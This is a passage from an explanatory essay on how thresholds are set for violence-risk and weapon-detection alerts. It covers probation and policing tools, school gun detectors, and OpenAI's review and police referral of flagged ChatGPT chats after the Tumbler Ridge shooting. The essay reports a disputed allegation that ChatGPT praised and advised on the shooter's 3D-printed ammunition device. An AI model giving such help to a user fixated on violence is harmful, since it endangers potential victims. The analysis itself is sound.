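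Pollanen uses 50% because it matches a familiar legal standard, "more likely than not", and doesn't propose it as a rule for all detention decisions. The threshold should arguably be higher. US federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous, which federal judges in a 1982 survey put at about 75% on average. Pollanen also cites a cost–benefit analysis in which Stevenson and Mayson put the necessary risk well above 50%. Under the simple rule, a threshold above 50% implies that detaining a harmless person is worse than failing to prevent a violent offence, which someone can reasonably believe when detention lasts for months.

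If a needless phone call does a hundredth as much harm as a useful one prevents, calling someone is worthwhile when their probability of violence is above about 1%. At a 3% base rate, the agency should therefore phone everyone.

How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would become a shooting victim within 18 months. Of the 500 people at highest predicted risk, almost 17% became victims. Flagging all 500 would therefore be wrong about five times in six, yet Heller and colleagues calculate that it would justify spending up to $190,900 per person on a service that halved the risk. They see legal, ethical and practical barriers to using the same predictions for law enforcement.

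The wording of a flag can also mislead, since a judge who reads "high risk" may well assume that violence is likely. Pollanen proposes printing the precision next to the label, along with the number of people a court would have to detain to prevent one offence.

### The average flagged case and the case at the threshold

Precision is an average over everyone above the threshold, but the cost rule applies to each person separately. A flag can therefore be precise enough overall while its threshold is too low, because the people just above the threshold are less likely to be real threats than the average flagged person.

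Severson and colleagues report how many defendants at each level of a six-point score had a new arrest or charge of any kind. The last column below shows the calculated average for everyone at that score or higher.

| Score | Defendants | New arrest or charge at this score | At this score or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,825 | 12.2% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 2,158 | 20.3% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 1,940 | 28.1% | 32.2% |
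| 5 | 867 | 34.0% | 37.0% |
| 6 | 772 | 40.4% | 40.4% |

Suppose a court considers supervision justified when the chance of a new arrest or charge is at least 25%. It should then flag only defendants who score 4 or more. Flagging everyone who scores 3 or more gives a precision of 27.7%, but that average includes 2,158 defendants who score exactly 3 and have only a 20.3% chance.

The 3.2 figure for a 10:1 cost ratio is also an average across flagged cases. A flag with that likelihood ratio does as much good as harm overall, because the strongest cases make up for the weakest. The threshold is in the right place only when the evidence in the weakest flagged case has a likelihood ratio of 3.2, which makes the ratio for the flag as a whole higher.

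### How much better the models would have to be

Better models and richer data may raise the likelihood ratio, and the bound doesn't limit how high it can go, but the necessary gains are large. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a tool that now has a likelihood ratio of 4 would need a 25-fold improvement to justify a response if a missed threat is considered 10 times as bad as a false alarm. It would need a 250-fold improvement for half its alarms to be correct. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the required improvements would be 2,500-fold and 25,000-fold.

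Most of the improvement would have to come from fewer false positives, since sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008) describes an instrument with a sensitivity of 73% and a false positive rate of 37%. If 3.6% of patients committed a serious assault within six months, as in one study, hospitals using the instrument would have to detain 15 patients to prevent one from acting violently. Raising its sensitivity by a fifth would reduce that number only to 13.

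Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. Consider a setting where one case in 100,000 is a real threat and a missed threat is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A system that catches half of all threats can then flag at most one in 20,000 harmless cases before its false alarms outweigh the threats it catches. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, a tester would need about 60,000 harmless cases without a false alarm, and more if any occurred.

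Combining independent signals could greatly improve predictions, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Five independent signals with a ratio of 4 each would give a combined ratio of 1,024. But signals about the same person usually overlap, and Buchanan reports that combining several instruments did not seem to improve predictions. Pollanen doubts that criminal records can yield a tenfold gain and opposes collecting more invasive data to get one.

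The Chicago result is the best evidence that much higher ratios are possible. The 500 people at highest risk were 106 times as likely as the average resident to become shooting victims, which implies a likelihood ratio above 100. Part of that ratio comes from comparing people in police records with the whole city. A pretrial tool must distinguish among people who have all been arrested, and as Buchanan notes, a criminal record predicts little in a group where everyone has one. The Chicago model predicted victims, so it also does not show that anyone can identify attackers equally well.

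Some violence may be unpredictable however much data a model has. Buchanan suggests that chance may partly determine whether a particular person becomes violent, so that if the same months happened again, different patients would attack someone. If nobody's true risk is above 20%, no flag can have a precision above 20%. This is less of a problem for detection, such as spotting a gun on camera, because the gun is already there and the system doesn't have to predict a future event.

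Violence is rarer over a shorter period, so a short-term flag needs stronger evidence to be right as often. If 3% of people become violent over a year, at a steady rate, only about 0.06% do so in a given week, and a flag about the coming week needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,700 to be right half the time. A person's plans and circumstances do have less time to change in a shorter period, which could make prediction easier. Clinicians told researchers that their short-term predictions were better, but the reviews Buchanan cites found no such advantage once they accounted for base rates.

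## Who chooses the threshold, and what pushes them

An alert usually has to pass several thresholds, and different people set them. A vendor ships its software with a cut-off score. The contract may include a performance target, which limits how far the vendor can move the cut-off. The school or police force that buys the system chooses who receives alerts and which ones go straight to the police. A reviewer decides how much an object has to look like a gun before passing the image on, and a dispatcher's rules determine how many officers go and how urgently. In the United States, the law also requires officers to have reasonable suspicion to stop someone and probable cause to arrest them.

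### One alert at Kenwood High School

In October 2025, Omnilert's software mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The image passed the software's threshold and triggered an alert. According to a lawsuit by the student and three friends, eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that somebody had cancelled the alert as a false identification more than ten minutes earlier, but the officers had not seen the cancellation.

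Having several thresholds can also make those at each stage less careful. A vendor can justify a low cut-off because a reviewer will look at the image. The reviewer can forward a doubtful image because the police will see for themselves. The police may then trust the alert more than the vendor or the reviewer did, because it has already passed two checks.

### The ratio that Philadelphia's officials gave

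In 2005, Philadelphia's probation and parole department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of the people it supervised would commit murder. Officers typically had 150 to 200 cases each, so most people got little more than a monthly check-in. The department wanted to concentrate on the few who were dangerous.

For *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (2009), Berk, Sherman and colleagues asked officials to compare the two errors. The officials thought missing a future killer would be very serious. False alarms troubled them much less, because the main consequence was extra services, which might do the person good anyway. When "pushed to quantify" this, they broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers also tried ratios from 7:1 to 12:1, and the forecasts changed too little for anyone to object.

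The forecasts came from a random forest, a method that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. The researchers adjusted how often murder cases appeared in each tree's training data until the model made roughly ten false alarms for every miss. They then tested it on about 33,000 cases not used to build it. Prosecutors charged 345 of these people with murder or attempted murder within two years. The model had flagged 147 of them and missed 198. It had also raised 2,193 false alarms, or about 11 for every miss.

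The number of false alarms per miss doesn't measure how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so that result only looks like what the officials asked for. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the model's errors total 2,193 + 1,980, or 4,173. Flagging nobody would have meant 345 misses, for a total of 3,450. By the officials' own ratio, taken literally, the department would have done better without the forecasts, even if extra supervision had prevented every murder it was meant to prevent. The forecasts break even only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

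The officials may really have held a view closer to that. If most false alarms led to useful services, the average false alarm did very little harm, and 10:1 was too low. The people under supervision might have given a lower figure, because closer supervision can mean more appointments, and Berk and colleagues note that missing one can lead to prison.

The department never used the murder model on new cases. It switched to a tool that forecast any serious offence within two years, including robbery, aggravated assault and sexual crimes, and put the first version into daily use in March 2009. Officials had again started with a ratio of 10:1, but the resulting model rated far more people high-risk than the department could supervise. Its leaders calculated that they could give the closest supervision to at most about 15% of cases. The researchers rebuilt the model several times and ended with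 about 2.6 false alarms per miss. The ratio fell because the department had limited staff, not because officials had changed their view of how much harm each error did.

The limit later loosened slightly as the department became more comfortable with a larger high-risk caseload, and the share of people rated high-risk rose from 12% in the first live version to about 15% in the third. The department ran nearly 115,000 new cases through the three versions in roughly two and a half years.

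The ratio can reverse when an alarm leads to a different response. In later work on defendants who might not appear in court, Berk and colleagues treated a false alarm as twice as bad as a miss. A false alarm could keep someone in jail before trial, while a miss meant that a defendant failed to turn up.

### Durham's preference for cautious errors

Geoffrey Barnes, one of the Philadelphia researchers, later helped Durham Constabulary in England build the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It used 34 facts about an arrested person, mostly from their criminal history, to forecast whether they would offend in the next two years. A high rating predicted a serious offence, a moderate rating predicted only lesser offences, and a low rating predicted none. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that people rated moderate could join Checkpoint, a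 programme that dealt with offences without prosecution. Someone wrongly rated high could therefore miss a chance to avoid court.

The model's builders consulted the police about which errors to avoid. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Sheena Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, says the worst error would be to rate someone low-risk who turned out to be high-risk. The team called overestimates of risk "cautious" errors and underestimates "dangerous" errors, and built the model to make fewer dangerous errors even if that meant more cautious ones.

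It did so when they tested it on 14,882 custody decisions from 2013. In 332 cases, HART gave a high rating to someone who committed no further offence. In 108 cases, it gave a low rating to someone who committed a serious one. That is about three very cautious errors for each very dangerous one. The table compares HART with the two Philadelphia models, counting a high rating as an alert.

| | Philadelphia, murder | Philadelphia, serious offences | Durham, serious offences |
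|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1.0% | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| Share rated high-risk | 7% | 16% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 43% | 61% | 53% |
| Precision | 6% | 38% | 34% |
| False alarms per miss | 11 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The figures for serious offences in Philadelphia overstate the model's performance, because they come from the cases that the researchers used to build it. On a separate set of older cases, sensitivity fell from 61% to 35%. HART's sensitivity also fell on new cases, to 53% from the 73% that its builders had estimated. Its false alarms per miss fell from 2.8 to 2.2, so missed serious offences had become more common relative to false alarms, although nobody had changed the model's settings. An agency that chooses a ratio therefore has to keep checking that it still gets that ratio.

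The University of Cambridge also quotes a claim that HART was 98% accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error. This presumably refers to people with a low rating, of whom 97.6% committed no serious offence in the 2013 data. Rating everyone low would have scored 88%, because 88% of all the people arrested committed no serious offence. The 98% figure also doesn't count HART's misses among the people who did commit a serious offence, about 41% of whom it rated moderate.

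Custody officers had to record their own forecasts alongside HART's. Oswald and colleagues report that the officers avoided both extremes, rated 61% of people moderate risk and agreed with the model only 55.5% of the time. An officer who is reluctant to call anyone high-risk applies a higher threshold for that rating, even though no policy mentions it.

Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that HART was slightly better overall than custody sergeants in a two-year pilot. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* describes the tool as "previously developed and used" by Durham police, which suggests that the force has since stopped using it.

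### Hidden settings and a buyer that refused

Philadelphia and Durham are unusual because outsiders can examine their choices. According to The Conversation, vendors or agencies quietly set alert thresholds in policing that the public often cannot see. Dozens of US cities use AI policing tools, but no public registry lists them all. Some police departments have strict policies on when technology may replace an officer's judgement, while others have none. Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025) report in *RUDI* that UK police forces lack national guidance on developing algorithms and so proceed by trial and error. Medicine is more open about such trade-offs, and trauma care has norms for how many severe injuries may be rated too low.

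A buyer that can't see a detector's threshold can still count its alarms. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania trialed Wi-AI, a detector made by CurvePoint, a spinoff of Carnegie Mellon University. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that suggest a hidden weapon. The system struggled to tell weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector after it keeps mistaking everyday* (2026). The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said it was nowhere near that, and the school had switched it off by mid-November 2026.

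CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that Hempfield was a test site rather than a live deployment and blamed the building's conditions for the unreliable results. The district will get its money back because the system never went into full use, but is still open to testing the technology again.

Hempfield was in a strong position to refuse because it had tried the detector before relying on it, could recover what it had paid, and already had walk-through detectors called OpenGate. Two months earlier, the district had announced that it would spend $121,000 from a federal safety grant on OpenGate systems for its five elementary schools, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems to all 5* (2026). A school with a long contract and no other detector might have kept the alarms on and learned to ignore them.

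Even so, the school's target was poor. If 1,000 people walk in one morning and none has a weapon, a detector that is 95% accurate raises 50 false alarms. A system could have met Hempfield's target and still stopped dozens of students a day over water bottles. The school would have learned more from a limit on false alarms per day and a test using real weapons.

### Why a miss usually weighs more

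The public learns the names of the victims of a missed attack, and the attack may lead to an inquiry into who ignored which warning. False alarms are spread across many people and places, and often nobody counts them. Berk and colleagues trace the caution of US judges and parole boards to the case of Willie Horton, a prisoner who committed violent crimes while on temporary release and became an issue in the 1988 presidential election. Philadelphia's probation department also had reason to worry, because murders strongly influenced how the public judged it. In 2006, the people it supervised made up more than 22% of those arrested for murder in the city.

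An agency can end up with a very low threshold even if no one there has decided that false alarms are harmless. Suppose a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 9.1% if the response works. The agency suffers the full consequences of a miss, through lawsuits and resignations, but only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm, because the rest falls on the person stopped. A miss is then 100 times as bad as a false alarm for the agency, so its threshold falls to 1%. If one public miss makes the agency more afraid of the next, it may lower the threshold again.

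In *Policing Terror Threats and False Positives*, Kilburn, Costanza and colleagues (2011) propose the term "hypervigilance" for the extreme version, in which an agency deliberately pursues as many possible threats as it can and accepts the false alarms. They use it to describe US counterterrorism policy after 2001. They say nobody could work out the policy's costs and benefits, because data on how many attacks the extra security had stopped were not available, and they do not claim that the policy was a mistake. Without such data, a low threshold is hard to criticize, since an agency can always suggest that it has prevented an attack.

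A vendor's incentives depend partly on what the contract measures. New York City's contract for ShotSpotter counted every alert as a success, even the false ones. The vendor could therefore have raised its Manhattan score for February 2022 from 78% to 90% by sending 165 more false alerts, without detecting one more shooting. There is no sign that it did this, but a contract shouldn't reward it. A contract that also charged the vendor for each false alert would give it a reason to raise the threshold.

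Liability can also favour alarms. If a school dismisses an alert and a shooting follows, the alert is evidence that the school had a warning. A student whom police search after a false alarm has to show who caused the harm, and the vendor, the school and the police may blame one another.

The Kenwood students sued all three on 17 November 2026, alleging negligence and civil rights violations (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Eberhart that the students' lawyers will have to prove a direct link between Omnilert's product and the harm, but that later decisions by school staff and police do not necessarily cancel the company's own negligence. If the court holds Omnilert responsible, vendors will have a financial reason to count false alarms when they choose a cut-off.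 If it holds only the school and the police responsible, they will have to press vendors for better settings through their contracts.

Staffing is probably the more dependable restraint, because it applies to every alert and doesn't require anyone to sue. Philadelphia's officials gave up 10:1 as soon as they saw how many people they would have to supervise. But staffing depends on what an agency can afford, which may have little to do with how much of a burden it should place on the people it flags. A well-funded agency could keep a very low threshold, and one that cuts its staff might have to ignore cases that deserve a response.

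Privacy law also makes false alarms more of a burden for police. EU data protection rules prohibit police from making decisions with serious adverse effects based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them with safeguards. In practice, a person usually has to look at the case, so every extra alert takes up staff time. Police also have to show that their use of personal data is necessary and proportionate, which is harder when most of the people they flag are harmless.

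### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI that evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching police, fire or medical services, or triages emergency patients. The same class includes police tools that assess whether someone is likely to offend, reoffend or become a victim of crime, so it probably covers VioGén, Spain's domestic abuse tool. Since February 2025, the Act has banned tools that predict crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits. A camera that detects guns does not clearly fit any of the high-risk categories, because it recognises an object and does not assess a person.

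Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. They must also design the systems so that a person can understand their limits, avoid relying on them automatically and override them. Agencies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

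The Act comes close to requiring providers to disclose error rates, but it sets no minimum accuracy and does not require them to publish their threshold or cost ratio. It also lets providers choose the "relevant" measures of accuracy. A provider might report overall accuracy, which can be very high even for a system that misses every rare threat, although a regulator could object that this measure isn't relevant. The instructions for an emergency call system will go into a public EU database, but the Act exempts police risk tools from publishing theirs.

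The United States has no general federal rule that makes vendors or police publish a threshold or an error rate. For British police, Oswald and colleagues wrote a checklist called ALGO-CARE, which addresses the choice of threshold more directly than the AI Act does. It includes questions about whether a force can justify its percentages of false positives and false negatives, and about its reasons for any precautionary approach to misses. Oswald and colleagues proposed it as guidance, so a force breaks no law by leaving those questions unanswered.

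## When a chatbot company tells the police about a user

A police force that uses a risk tool answers to the public, in principle, for how it treats the people it flags. When a chatbot company monitors its users, it writes the criteria, applies them to private conversations and decides which of those conversations the police will see.

### From a flag to a referral

Under the procedure OpenAI set out in April 2026, automated tools flag conversations for a trained reviewer. The tools range from simple blocklists to AI models that reason about a conversation. The reviewer considers the flagged passage, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, then dismisses the case, escalates it or bans the user.

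OpenAI investigates escalated cases, which it calls a "limited subset", in more depth and rates their overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI's statement doesn't list the criteria or their weights.

OpenAI sets a higher threshold for referring users to the police than for banning them. It bans people for breaking its rules on violence, but it doesn't report most of those cases. It refers someone only if it also sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no appeal against a referral.

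A ban alone is a weak response to a dangerous person. It takes away one tool, which may matter if they wanted help with a plan, but it also ends the conversation in which the company saw the danger. If the person opens a second account, the company has to find them again.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, Canada. Human reviewers considered whether the account had broken the usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned it but did not refer it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

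On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and gave that account to the police. The company's existing system for spotting banned users who return had not detected her.

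OpenAI met Canadian ministers two weeks after the shooting, and O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February. She promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now. That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

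### What OpenAI changed

The reviewers in June 2025 had looked for planning. O'Leary explains that under the newer criteria, reviewers can find risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of the violence. For example, a user might write for weeks about hating classmates and about guns, but never name a victim or a day. Reviewers may find no plan in those messages, but they can now take the fixation and the interest in weapons into account. The danger must still be imminent and credible, so an isolated violent fantasy should not lead to a referral.

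"Imminent" fits the Tumbler Ridge case badly because the attack came almost eight months after the ban. If the word means within days or weeks, the reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June 2025, and a referral would have required a looser reading of the word as well as the new criteria. OpenAI has not said how far ahead its reviewers should look. Looking further ahead would catch more people who are dangerous but not yet ready to act, but it would also flag many who will change their minds.

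The claim that OpenAI would now refer the account is also hard to test, because the people making it knew what the user had gone on to do. A fairer test would mix her file with those of banned users who never hurt anyone, and have reviewers apply the new criteria without knowing the outcomes. This would show whether they would refer her account and how many harmless users they would also refer.

O'Leary says that experts began helping to refine the criteria "several months" before her letter, so the change may well have come before the shooting. OpenAI would then have already loosened its criteria when the shooting happened, and an account it had banned earlier would have met them. She does not mention any review of earlier bans. A company that lowers its threshold has to decide whether to reopen cases it closed under the old one, and here that decision could have mattered more than the new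 criteria.

### What the lawsuits allege

Victims, families, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in a federal court in California. The central allegation, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), is that the company was negligent because it did not tell the police about the chats. Victims and families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). That accusation concerns what ChatGPT wrote to her, so it could succeed even if a court found that OpenAI had no duty to alert anyone.

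OpenAI has acknowledged the flag, the ban, the second account and the absence of a referral, but what ChatGPT told her is in dispute. The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and advised her on improving it. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively. By its count, the chatbot refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

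Those numbers help OpenAI against one accusation because they suggest that the chatbot often refused her requests. They may hurt it on the other because OpenAI's own model treated a request as unacceptable 1,800 times. How much the refusals should have worried a reviewer depends on what she asked for and how many came before the ban.

On 3 December 2026 the judge ordered the chat logs to be released on 8 December, with narrow redactions and without the conversations about weapons and explosives. Outsiders can then compare most of the quotations with the full conversations.

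### What 200 referrals can reveal

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly six million for each referral.

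The count includes both correct referrals and false alarms, and it leaves out missed escalations. It does put an upper limit on the false positive rate, because even if every referral was wrong, OpenAI referred only about one harmless user in six million that quarter. But any share of the referrals, from none to all, could have been false.

Any judgment of the 200 referrals depends on how many users were preparing serious violence during the quarter, which nobody knows. If it was one in a million, or 1,200 people, OpenAI would have missed at least 1,000 of them even if every referral was correct. If it was one in ten million, or 120 people, at least 80 of the 200 referrals would have been false alarms. An increase in referrals next quarter would be just as ambiguous, because it could come from looser criteria, more users, faster reviewers or more violence.

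OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests from January to June 2026. Officials made these requests to the company, so the figures don't show how often OpenAI contacts the police unprompted.

The same page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation to NCMEC, the US clearing house for them, over those six months. That is about 300 times the rate of the violence referrals. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and an image or video can itself be evidence of the crime. A reviewer who refers a user for possible violence usually has to predict what the user will do. A legal duty to report threats could therefore produce many reports without the clear evidence that child exploitation reports often contain.

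### The people who read the flagged chats

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI's April statement does not give the team's size or the length of its queue.

If the software flagged one weekly user in 100,000, reviewers would receive 12,000 accounts a week. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 3,000 hours, or the full working week of 75 people. Flagging one user in 10,000 would take 750 people, before any deeper investigation. A company that makes its software more sensitive without hiring more reviewers would mostly get a longer queue of accounts waiting for review.

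A correctly flagged chat can still become a missed escalation if nobody reviews it in time. If a user writes on Monday about an attack planned for Wednesday and a reviewer opens the chat on Friday, the victims get no warning, even if the software and the reviewer both classify the chat correctly. Reading the highest-scoring chats first helps when someone states a plan outright. It helps less with the users the newer criteria are meant to catch, because someone who never mentions a target or a date will probably score lower, and the reviewer has to read more of the conversation to see the danger.

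### Was a referral right?

OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that the company supports this with links to two news reports.

One case concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI reportedly passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

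The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in custody for nearly two months over something he would never have done. The absence of an attack is consistent with both possibilities. The arrest doesn't show which is true either, because it resulted from the referral. Better evidence would come from outside the chat, such as a weapon he had recently bought, a written plan or a relative who had heard the same threats. Investigators would also need to see ChatGPT's replies, because without them they can't tell whether a message that looks like a confession was an answer to a question the chatbot asked in a story.

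The other report describes a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Police can check a stalking accusation more easily, since the victim can confirm whether it happened and may have kept the messages. For the same reason, a correct referral in this case would be weak evidence that OpenAI can recognise violence before it starts.

OpenAI could make its record easier to judge by reporting how often police found supporting evidence outside the chat, and how long each referral took after the first flag. To find missed escalations, the company can check after an attack, as it did after Tumbler Ridge, whether it had already flagged the attacker, and whether it dismissed the flag or stopped at a ban. Publishing those results for every known attacker with an account would show how often its reviewers had seen a warning and decided against a referral, but the count would leave out users whose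 plans failed or never became known.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company says the report will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing the number of bans or referral counts by country.

### Therapists and the duty to warn

The closest legal comparison is with therapists. In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The state later limited therapists'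 liability to cases where a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. There are good reasons to accept that distinction. A therapist has met the patient, knows some of their history and can ask follow-up questions, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI reads text from a stranger who may be writing a novel or using a false name. The therapist's duty also covers a few dozen patients, while OpenAI's would cover more than a billion people. And if Van Rootselaar never identified a target, even a therapist might not have been liable under California's narrower rule.

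The comparison is stronger once an employee has read the chats. OpenAI's reviewers had examined this account, judged it bad enough to ban and considered a referral. A duty limited to such cases would not require companies to search everyone's conversations, but it would give them a reason to review fewer chats, since the duty would apply only to chats an employee had read. To prevent that, lawmakers would also have to require some monitoring, which is a much larger demand.

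*Tarasoff* also shows that telling the police may not be enough. The psychologist told them, and they released the man. In Tumbler Ridge, a referral in June 2025 would have given officers months to act, but whether it helped would have depended on what they found and what the law allowed them to do.

British Columbia considers OpenAI's failure to act negligent. Premier David Eby called the company's withdrawal from mediation "inexcusable and disgraceful" and backed 30 new lawsuits by witnesses (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia because they raise questions about the province's policing, mental health care, firearms rules and schools.

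Canadian law has tended to permit warnings more clearly than it requires them. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a British Columbia case, the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a man's plan to kill, even though legal privilege covered their conversation. The court asked whether the danger was clear, serious and imminent, and accepted that an identifiable group of possible victims could be enough. PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, has also long let companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Neither rule requires a chatbot company to call the police, and the commitments in O'Leary's letter are company promises rather than legal duties.

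### The privacy case against reporting more

People tell chatbots things they would not say to anyone who knows them. A novelist may plot a fictional murder in detail, and someone whose partner beats them may describe wanting him dead. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they do not want to act on. Privacy advocates argue that none of these people should have to wonder whether a stranger will read the conversation and send officers to their home. If companies report more often, people who do intend violence may also learn to hide it.

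The numbers support part of this argument. If broader criteria led OpenAI to refer one harmless user in a million to the police each quarter, that would be 1,200 people, six times the total it refers now. Some would live in countries where the police are dangerous or where the offence is political. The Brazilian case also shows that a user's messages can pass through a foreign police agency before reaching the user's own government.

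The argument is much weaker when a user has named a victim and a date, because few people would expect a doctor or a friend to keep that secret. It is strongest against a duty to report vague signs of risk, because harmless people show those signs too, and a company that fears being sued for missing a threat will interpret them broadly. The June 2025 account could count as a clear threat or a vague sign, depending on what it contained.

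Companies can also respond without contacting the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the user's account if this happens several times. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Such an alert might have mattered in Tumbler Ridge, where, according to the judge's ruling, the user had identified herself as a minor. But it would have required a linked account, and OpenAI didn't introduce parental controls until months after the ban.

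OpenAI's ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers without requiring any sign of violent intent. This also restricts teenagers who are only curious and adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers, although those adults can confirm their age.

### Why OpenAI handles self-harm differently

Gizmodo explains that ChatGPT is supposed to acknowledge the feelings of users who say they want to hurt themselves and steer them towards help, while plans to hurt someone else go to human reviewers who can contact the police. According to OpenAI's April statement, ChatGPT also directs users at risk of self-harm to local crisis lines and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust. Parents may be notified if the system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager, and OpenAI was preparing a feature that would let adults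 name a trusted contact.

Threats to others differ morally from self-harm because the potential victim doesn't know about the danger and hasn't agreed to run the risk. In self-harm cases, the person in danger is the one talking to the chatbot, and may accept help if offered. Police who arrive unexpectedly could frighten or injure that person, and other users who heard about it might stop talking. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and gave privacy as its reason.

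The number of cases also differs greatly. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week. No police service could visit them all, but a chatbot can easily show each of them a crisis line, so the threshold for showing one can be very low.

Some people are a danger to both themselves and others. Van Rootselaar killed herself after killing eight people, and Gizmodo notes that OpenAI described its approach amid coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut reportedly linked to ChatGPT. Reviewers therefore need to see a user's suicidal and violent messages together. If a system responds to a suicidal message only with a helpline, a reviewer may never compare it with a violent message the same user sent weeks earlier.

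## Checking an alarm before anyone acts on it

OpenAI has a person read a flagged conversation before it contacts the police, and gun-detection companies have a person look at a flagged image. A good second check removes most false alarms but few real threats, which can work better than raising the threshold.

### The arithmetic of a second look

In the hypothetical million-case system, the middle threshold produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false alarms. Suppose a reviewer checks them all and forwards 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false alarms.

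| | Middle threshold | High threshold | Middle threshold and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats caught | 95 | 70 | 85.5 |
| Missed escalations | 5 | 30 | 14.5 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% | 14.6% |

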